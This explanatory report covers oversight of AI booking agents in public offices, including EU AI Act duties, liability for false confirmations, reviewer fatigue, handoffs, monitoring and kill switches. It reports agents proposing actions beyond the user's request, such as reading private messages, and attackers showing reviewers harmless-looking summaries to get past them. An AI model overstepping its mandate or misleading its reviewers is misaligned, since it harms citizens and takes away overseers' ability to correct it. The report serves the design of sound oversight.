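- AI that helps authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits.

An agent that books passport renewals does neither. An agent that books a residence-permit visit for anyone who asks doesn't examine the application either. But if it asks about income and marriage and turns away people who seem not to qualify, it has begun to examine applications. An office could unknowingly change the legal position by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, perhaps to spare people a pointless visit.

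Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for example because they perform only a "narrow procedural task". Examples in the Act's preamble include turning unstructured data into structured data and detecting duplicate applications. An agent that turns "a permit for my wife" into the correct service code does something similar. The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, so a benefits agent that both checked eligibility and predicted who would miss an appointment could not use it. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its reasons before launch. A passport office doesn't need the exemption, because its agent isn't on the list.

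The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III start on 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The duty in Article 50(1) to tell people that they are dealing with AI applies to a much wider group of agents, including one that only books passport appointments. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The provider must design the system so that people learn this by their first interaction, unless it is obvious. A chat window with a robot icon may make it obvious, but a natural-sounding voice on the telephone does not. An authority that has an agent built and runs it under its own name is the provider under the Act, so it can't leave this duty to its supplier.

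Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. People must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each booking. An employee who watches thousands of bookings and can halt the agent might satisfy it, but each refusal would still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR. The employee might also miss many mistakes.

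### Who answers for a wrong confirmation

Suppose an agent sends a citizen the message "you're booked for Thursday", but no appointment exists and the citizen loses a day's pay. The citizen could try to hold the office or its supplier responsible, and the office might blame the citizen for not checking.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited the airline's website after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. But the airline's policy, stated on another page of its website, was not to grant the discount after travel, and it refused to give Moffatt the discount.

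Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected the argument, observing that it would make the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

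A government lawyer should take the ruling seriously, because blaming the chatbot is unlikely to persuade a court anywhere. But the ruling doesn't settle what a public office owes. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, even in British Columbia. Moffatt was also a paying customer who had lost money that the airline was free to refund, whereas a public office often can't lawfully deliver what its agent promised. For example, a chatbot can't extend a permit to Monday if it expires by law on Friday.

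Under the doctrine of *legitimate expectation*, English courts can hold a public body to a clear and unqualified promise unless the body has a sufficient public reason to break it, but they won't make the body act beyond its legal powers. A confirmation of an appointment for Thursday at 9:15 is clear, and the office can easily honour it by seeing the person. A message that a permit "stays valid until your appointment" gives the holder much less protection if the permit legally expires sooner.

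In Germany, an authority's promise to issue a particular administrative act binds it only in written form, and an ordinary chat message normally does not meet that requirement. A citizen who relied on wrong information can still claim damages from the state, but has to show that an official culpably breached a duty. When an agent makes the mistake, no official has acted at that moment, so the citizen would have to find fault in how officials chose, tested or supervised the agent. An office that knew about false confirmations and never compared its messages with its calendar would have a weak defence. The Green politician Süleyman Zorba said in the debate Heute covered that Austria's new law leaves responsibility for errors unresolved.

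A notice in the chat that only a message with a booking number confirms an appointment is stronger protection than Air Canada's correct page elsewhere on its website, because citizens see the notice while they are booking. It won't protect the office completely, because people who have just read "you're booked" may not realise that a number is missing, and an office that invites the public to book by chat can hardly expect them to distrust its messages.

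Claims against the supplier are harder, since the citizen usually has no contract with it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim under it for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for a lost day's pay alone. The citizen can also claim under the GDPR if the mistake breaches data protection law, for example because the office stored an appointment under the wrong name. They can claim from the office, and from the supplier if it broke its own duties or ignored the office's instructions. The citizen has to prove actual harm, not just a breach.

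In practice, the citizen will seek compensation from the office, and the office will try to recover the money from its supplier. It can do so only if the contract specifies who pays for which errors, gives the office access to the logs and requires the supplier to announce changes to the model.

The citizen should bear the loss for some mistakes. Someone who asks for Tuesday, approves a clear summary that says Tuesday and arrives on Thursday has no good claim. Approval is weaker evidence when the agent chose the official term that the citizen approved, as with the taxi driver who agreed to an ordinary licence renewal. If a citizen's own private agent asks for the wrong day, the office has done what it was asked, and the citizen would have to complain to the company that runs the agent.

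No court appears to have decided yet who pays when a government's booking agent confirms an appointment that doesn't exist. Few people would sue over a lost day's pay, so the first rulings may well come from cases where someone lost a benefit or a residence permit.

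## Where staff should approve, watch or take over

Staff can approve an action before it takes effect, supervise the agent while it works, take over a conversation when something triggers a handoff, or review a case after a citizen complains. Approval is known as having a human *in the loop*, while supervision, where the agent acts alone but a person watches and can intervene, is known as having a human *on the loop*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a third arrangement, *over the loop*, in which people set the goals and review overall results but don't look at individual cases.

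Staff approval can prevent a single wrongful booking, but it makes everyone wait. A supervisor can stop a fault that affects hundreds of people but will rarely notice that one citizen got the wrong date. A handoff to staff helps only if the agent detects that someone is in difficulty. Reviewing complaints helps people who notice a mistake and have the energy to report it, but usually after the harm has happened.

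### What a citizen's approval can settle

In a routine booking, the citizen knows best which time suits them. If Ana has approved Thursday at 9:15 after reading a clear summary, having a clerk approve it too only delays the booking.

Eligibility depends on the law, so someone who answers "yes" or "no" to "Are you entitled to a family permit?" is giving an opinion. A "yes" may be enough to book an appointment at which an official checks the papers. But a "no" isn't enough to refuse one, because people who are entitled to the permit but answer wrongly would be turned away.

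Staff can't rely on applicants to judge how urgent their own cases are either. Some don't know that their case is an emergency, and others exaggerate, which makes other people wait longer without their consent.

People also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group of 34 participants, who had to allow or deny every action, blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed the rest.

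Thirty of the 34 approved a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they still approved about a third of the unrequested actions. For example, 12 let the agent read private messages. Another group set rules in advance, such as "always ask before spending money". They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mostly because they chose "ask" and then said yes. Some people in this second group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between the groups is less certain than the first group's result.

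Nothing real was at stake, so citizens may check their own appointments more carefully. But an unwanted purchase is easier to notice than the wrong official name for a licence.

### The price of approving every booking

If clerks in the office with 2,000 bookings a day spent two minutes approving each one, they would need about 67 staff hours daily, the work of nearly ten full-time clerks. Two minutes is barely enough to read a conversation and compare it with the proposed appointment. If clerks can take a booking by telephone in four minutes, the agent would save only half the time they spend on each booking.

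Alternatively, software could flag the 5% of bookings most likely to be wrong or do harm, and clerks could review only those. They would review 100 bookings a day, which would take about 3.3 hours. If the software flags 80% of errors and clerks correct 90% of those, they correct 72% of all errors and the other 28% get through. With ten wrongful bookings a day, an average of 2.8 would get through daily, or 700 in a year of 250 working days.

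If clerks reviewed everything and also corrected 90% of the errors, they would fix nine a day instead of about seven. This would take an extra 63 hours of work a day, or about 35 hours for each additional error corrected. The office could probably help more people by having those clerks answer the phone.

Clerks who have to approve every booking might not correct 90% of the wrongful ones. Only one booking in 200 would be wrongful, so a clerk would see about one a day. Among flagged bookings, eight in 100 would be wrongful, so a clerk reviewing only those would see one every 25 minutes. If the monotony of approving correct bookings reduced the clerks' success rate to less than 72%, approving every booking would correct fewer errors than reviewing only the flagged ones, and would cost 20 times as much.

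Errors that staff miss may also affect the people with the most to lose. The office can at least flag every high-stakes appointment for review, however confident the agent seems. If the agent makes 2,000 bookings a day and one in 50 concerns a residence permit that is about to expire, reviewing those 40 at two minutes each takes 80 minutes a day.

### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

Keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds evidence suggesting that people can't do the job the policies give them. It also finds that the policies still make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility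 for the harm.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification and have to approve it before the agency could adopt the algorithm. For a booking agent, the evidence could come from a trial in which clerks review bookings that contain known mistakes.

Experiments show several ways reviewers fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. Expertise doesn't always help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

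*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an AI decision aid in 9% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook problems that the system doesn't flag, which is the main danger in selective review.

People who have to approve too many actions may stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of mishaps with agents that handle computer files. Poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Such reports can't show how common the problem is, but a clerk who has just approved 200 correct bookings will also be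 tempted to stop checking.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at it. The paper builds on Bainbridge's 1983 point about automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Much of the evidence comes from programmers and other automated work, not public offices, but the same effect is plausible in booking. A clerk who no longer makes appointments may forget that a taxi driver needs a different service from other drivers.

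Reviewers don't always trust automated advice too much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence that people do and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that found no such effect used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Experienced clerks who review a small number of real bookings are more like those experts than the online workers.

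Yan's experiment also gives selective review some support. A third group of 44 participants decided on only ten of the 18 actions, because a model approved the rest. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided on everything, so nearly halving the number of decisions reduced protection only slightly. But the model had referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, and the flags in a real office will miss some. Having fewer decisions to make also didn't make people more careful. If clerks corrected only 54% of the errors flagged for them instead of 90%, 57% of all errors would pass instead of 28%.

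No study in this group tested officials who review bookings, so an office has to measure how good its own reviewers are.

### Making the review easier to do well

The Singaporean digital regulator's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority [IMDA], 2026) recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. It calls continuous human oversight of everything agents do impractical at scale. A minister announced the framework on 22 January 2026 (Computer Weekly, 2026), and the revised version cited here, published in May, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. Its case studies mostly describe what companies did and rarely give the number of errors this prevented.

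IMDA wants requests for approval to be short and to make the risk clear. For a residence permit, the reviewer's screen could show, "Permit expires 12 March. Appointment is on 16 March." Google DeepMind has warned that attackers could try to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary would have little chance of noticing that it was misleading, so the booking system should supply the dates.

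Mitchell and colleagues point out that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. For flagged bookings, a clerk could therefore read the citizen's words and choose a service before the screen shows the agent's choice. Correcting a booking should also take no more effort than approving it, because tired clerks will approve a wrong booking if approval takes one click and a correction means filling in a form.

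IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve without looking, or that the agent makes few mistakes. In the example with eight wrongful bookings among 100 flagged ones, a careful reviewer would override about 7%, and fewer as the agent improved.

The office can get a clearer answer by adding invented bookings with known errors to the queue and counting how many the clerks catch. It can use test records so that no citizen is affected. Twenty bookings are too few for a precise estimate, because a clerk who catches 18 of them may have a true success rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%.

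Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise their own fatigue and helping them keep their skills. An office can do all of this by having reviewers spend part of each week at the counter, where they meet the people whose bookings went wrong.

### How much oversight each action needs

The table reflects whether the citizen can judge the action, how easily the office can undo it, and whether anyone would notice a mistake.

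| Action | Form of oversight | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | No approval. Staff check a random sample of answers. | There are too many answers to approve, and most mistakes do little harm. An answer that tells somebody they don't qualify counts as a refusal. |
| Book | The citizen approves. Staff also review bookings that fall after a deadline or have high stakes. | Citizens know which time suits them, but may not know what a late appointment will cost them. |
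| Move | The citizen approves. Staff also review moves to a date after a deadline. | A move can cost the citizen an earlier slot that they can't get back. |
| Cancel | The citizen approves, and the office holds the slot for a while. Staff approve any cancellation that the citizen didn't ask for. | People may give up their own appointments. Nobody has agreed to a cancellation after a recorded absence, and the record may be wrong. |
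| Refuse | Staff review every refusal before it becomes final. | People who are wrongly refused may never complain, and the law may require a person to make the decision. |
| Handle an urgent or vulnerable caller | Immediate handoff to trained staff | Somebody has to judge the urgency, and the harm can happen within hours. |

Citizens should keep their slot while staff review the booking. The booking system can save the slot as soon as the citizen agrees, and a clerk can check the booking during the next working hour and ring the citizen if something is wrong. This avoids the delay that makes approval unattractive, since a person who books on Sunday night still has the slot on Monday morning. The confirmation should tell the citizen that staff may contact them.

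Staff should check refusals before they take effect, because a citizen who reads "you can't apply here" may give up. The agent should tell the citizen that it can't complete the booking and that a member of staff will check. If 3% of requests ended like this, the office would have 60 cases a day, or five hours of work at five minutes each. Staff don't need to review rejections caused by simple calendar limits. If the booking system rejects a date because it is 61 days ahead, the citizen can choose another.

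Some companies divide up their agents' actions in a similar way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses high-risk tasks. The user does all the supervising in that design, but a public office can't leave it all to the applicant, who doesn't know the rules and can't see how the agent treats other people.

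### When the agent should hand over

An agent should transfer the conversation to a member of staff when:

- the citizen asks for a person, in whatever words
- they mention violence, homelessness, a medical emergency or a child at risk
- the first free slot falls after a deadline
- the agent has twice failed to understand the same detail or to confirm who is calling
- the agent can't tell whether a booking went through
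- the citizen disputes a refusal, a cancellation or an earlier booking
- somebody is trying to book for another person without a recorded permission.

Ordinary code can reliably detect a missed deadline or a second failed attempt. But the office depends on a language model to detect a mention of violence, and the model may misread an indirect remark such as "I can't have letters sent to the house". Every chat therefore needs a visible button for reaching a person, and every telephone call needs a key for this too.

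The office also has to decide how sensitive the triggers should be. Suppose 20 callers a day are in urgent need. A cautious setting might transfer 100 callers to staff, including 19 of the 20, while a stricter one might transfer 30, including 14 of the 20. With the cautious setting, staff reach five more people in urgent need but take 70 more calls, which add seven hours of work at six minutes each. That may be a poor use of staff time at a passport office, but it is worthwhile at a housing office, where those five people might otherwise sleep outside.

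At night there may be no staff available to take over. IMDA recommends that agents deny an action by default when they can't reach a human supervisor. This is safe for cancellations, because the citizen keeps the appointment, but it can harm a citizen who is trying to book, because somebody else may take the last slot available before their permit expires. When that is a risk, the agent should reserve the slot, record the case as waiting for staff and tell the citizen when somebody will call. If a caller is in danger, the agent should give them the number of an emergency service that is open.

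A citizen who has explained a problem to the agent shouldn't have to start again. The member of staff who takes over needs to see:

- the citizen's own words, not just a summary
- how reliably the citizen has proved who they are
- the current record in the booking system, including any slot on hold
- what the agent tried to do and what happened
- any rule that led to a refusal
- any deadline, and what the agent has already promised.

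*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) advises governments to design these screens with non-technical officials. A clerk needs to read "The agent tried to book Thursday at 9:15. We don't know whether it worked" rather than an entry such as "reserve slot 412: timeout", which is useful to a programmer.

A clerk who sees a problem needs to be able to do more than approve or reject what the agent proposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explains that Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who may change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. A clerk should be able to choose another service, use an emergency slot, extend a hold, restore a cancelled appointment and overturn a refusal. The booking system should ask for a reason when the clerk overrides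 a rule, but it shouldn't require a manager's permission for small changes such as moving a passport appointment.

### Watching a live agent

Public bodies are much more used to checking a system before they approve it than afterwards. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The officials said that oversight starts with an event in a project, such as a new kind of data, a new feature or the move from a prototype to wider use. Specialists in data protection or security then examine the project and can veto it. Oversight generally didn't continue after they had approved the project or the system had gone live.

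Six interviews can't show how common this is, and all the participants came from an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated. But the same pattern would work badly for a booking agent, because a supplier can change the model in an afternoon and the agent may make thousands of bookings before the next project meeting. The officials also said that heavy workloads made overseeing imperfect tools feel like an extra burden. An office should therefore budget staff hours for oversight and name someone responsible for the agent's daily results.

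Staff should check a random sample of bookings, including ones that no software flagged, because the software may miss some errors. A clerk who checked 50 a day would spend about an hour and 40 minutes a day and cover 250 in a five-day week. With an error rate of 0.5%, the office would usually find one or two wrongful bookings in the week's sample. It could investigate whenever it found four or more. This rule would detect a rise in the error rate to 2% within a week about 74% of the time, and would cause about two false alarms a year if the rate stayed at 0.5%.

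Even this is slow, because at an error rate of 2%, 40 citizens a day would get a wrong booking, or 200 by the end of the working week. The office also needs automatic alerts for warning signs it can detect within minutes, such as repeated tool calls, a jump in cancellations, or confirmations that don't match the calendar. Counting the callers who hang up or ask for a member of staff is useful too, because a new fault often shows in their behaviour first.

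Suppliers tend to advertise a different figure, the share of appointments scheduled without staff. Automaise's *62% of appointments scheduled without human intervention* reports that the company's voice assistant achieved this share for an unnamed public institution. The figure measures how much work staff were spared. Automaise gives no error rate, so readers can't tell how many of the appointments were right.

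If two agents each book 1,240 of an office's 2,000 appointments without help, both have a 62% automation rate, even if one gets six of them wrong and the other gets 124 wrong. An office can also raise this rate by making it harder to reach a person. The rate leaves out people who hang up or whom the agent wrongly refuses, since they never get an appointment. A better measure is the share of all requests, including abandoned ones, that led to the right appointment at the first attempt.

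The office's short log records times, tool calls and results. To work out what went wrong, the office also needs it to record the version of the model and of its instructions, who approved each action and how long each approval took. Nobody should be able to alter the log or delete it early.

IMDA recommends keeping such records intact and reviewing a system again after a new model, a changed tool or a new rule, with more scrutiny for bigger changes. For these reviews to close the gap that the German officials described, the supplier has to announce every update.

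Staff should write an incident report when the agent harms somebody or nearly does. If a clerk stops the agent from cancelling the wrong appointment, that citizen loses nothing, but the same fault may already have affected people whose bookings nobody checked. The report should state what happened, who noticed, how many people it may have affected and what the office has done for them. The British government plans to examine how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses with AI agents, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*.

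### Stopping the agent

An office should decide in advance when to stop its agent, because in the middle of an incident there will always be an argument for waiting a little longer. The rules could be:

- If the agent shows one citizen's booking to another, staff stop it at once.
- If cancellations in any ten minutes exceed three times the usual number, the booking system blocks further ones until somebody has looked.
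- If the agent sends several confirmations without an appointment in an hour, it stops booking but can still answer questions.
- If the weekly sample contains four wrongful bookings, the office investigates, and it suspends the affected service if they have the same cause.

Stopping one function is easier to justify than shutting everything down, so people will do it sooner. The employee on duty should be able to stop a function without asking a manager or the supplier. Restarting it should require more people, including someone who can explain what caused the problem.

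Few American federal agencies seem to have a written plan for shutting an agent down. Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), a two-page white paper, reports a March 2026 survey in which 29% said they had a documented "kill switch" procedure. The survey included more than 200 federal technology executives, according to GovExec's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026).

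The survey is weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Its sponsor, ServiceNow, sells software for controlling agents, and the white paper recommends that kind of "control tower". The respondents were executives, and several may work for the same agency. Only 37% said that their agency was running a pilot or had put agents into operation, so some of the agencies without a procedure had no agent to stop. The white paper also concludes that fewer than a third "have a kill switch", but the figure is for documented procedures, and an agency could have a kill switch without a documented procedure.

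In a MeriTalk survey of 100 federal IT decision-makers, 94% considered their organisations prepared on security and oversight, but only 35% had defined how human review or escalation would work. Banks have a similar problem. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, an expert, Chabria, says that a switch nobody has tested in live operation "isn't a control". He thinks a usable plan names who may stop the system, what triggers a stop, what replaces the system and who tells the customers.

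When the agent stops, whatever replaces it has to start with existing appointments. These remain valid because they are in the booking system, but citizens may not know this, so the office should tell them. Reminders should continue, which is easy if an ordinary program sends them. Staff should extend any temporary holds until they can reach the people concerned, and check every request whose outcome is unknown. If somebody arrives with a message from the agent but no appointment in the calendar, the office should see them that day if it can.

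New requests are harder to deal with. If clerks took all 2,000 bookings by telephone at four minutes each, they would need 133 hours a day, or about 19 full-time staff. Few offices could find that many people at short notice, so an office should keep its ordinary web calendar running alongside the agent and save the telephone for people who can't use the calendar or can't wait.

Staff must also remember how to book appointments themselves. IMDA warns that employees may forget how to do critical work by hand once agents have taken it over. The office can test whether clerks can still book by switching the agent off for a few announced hours every quarter and having them take the calls.
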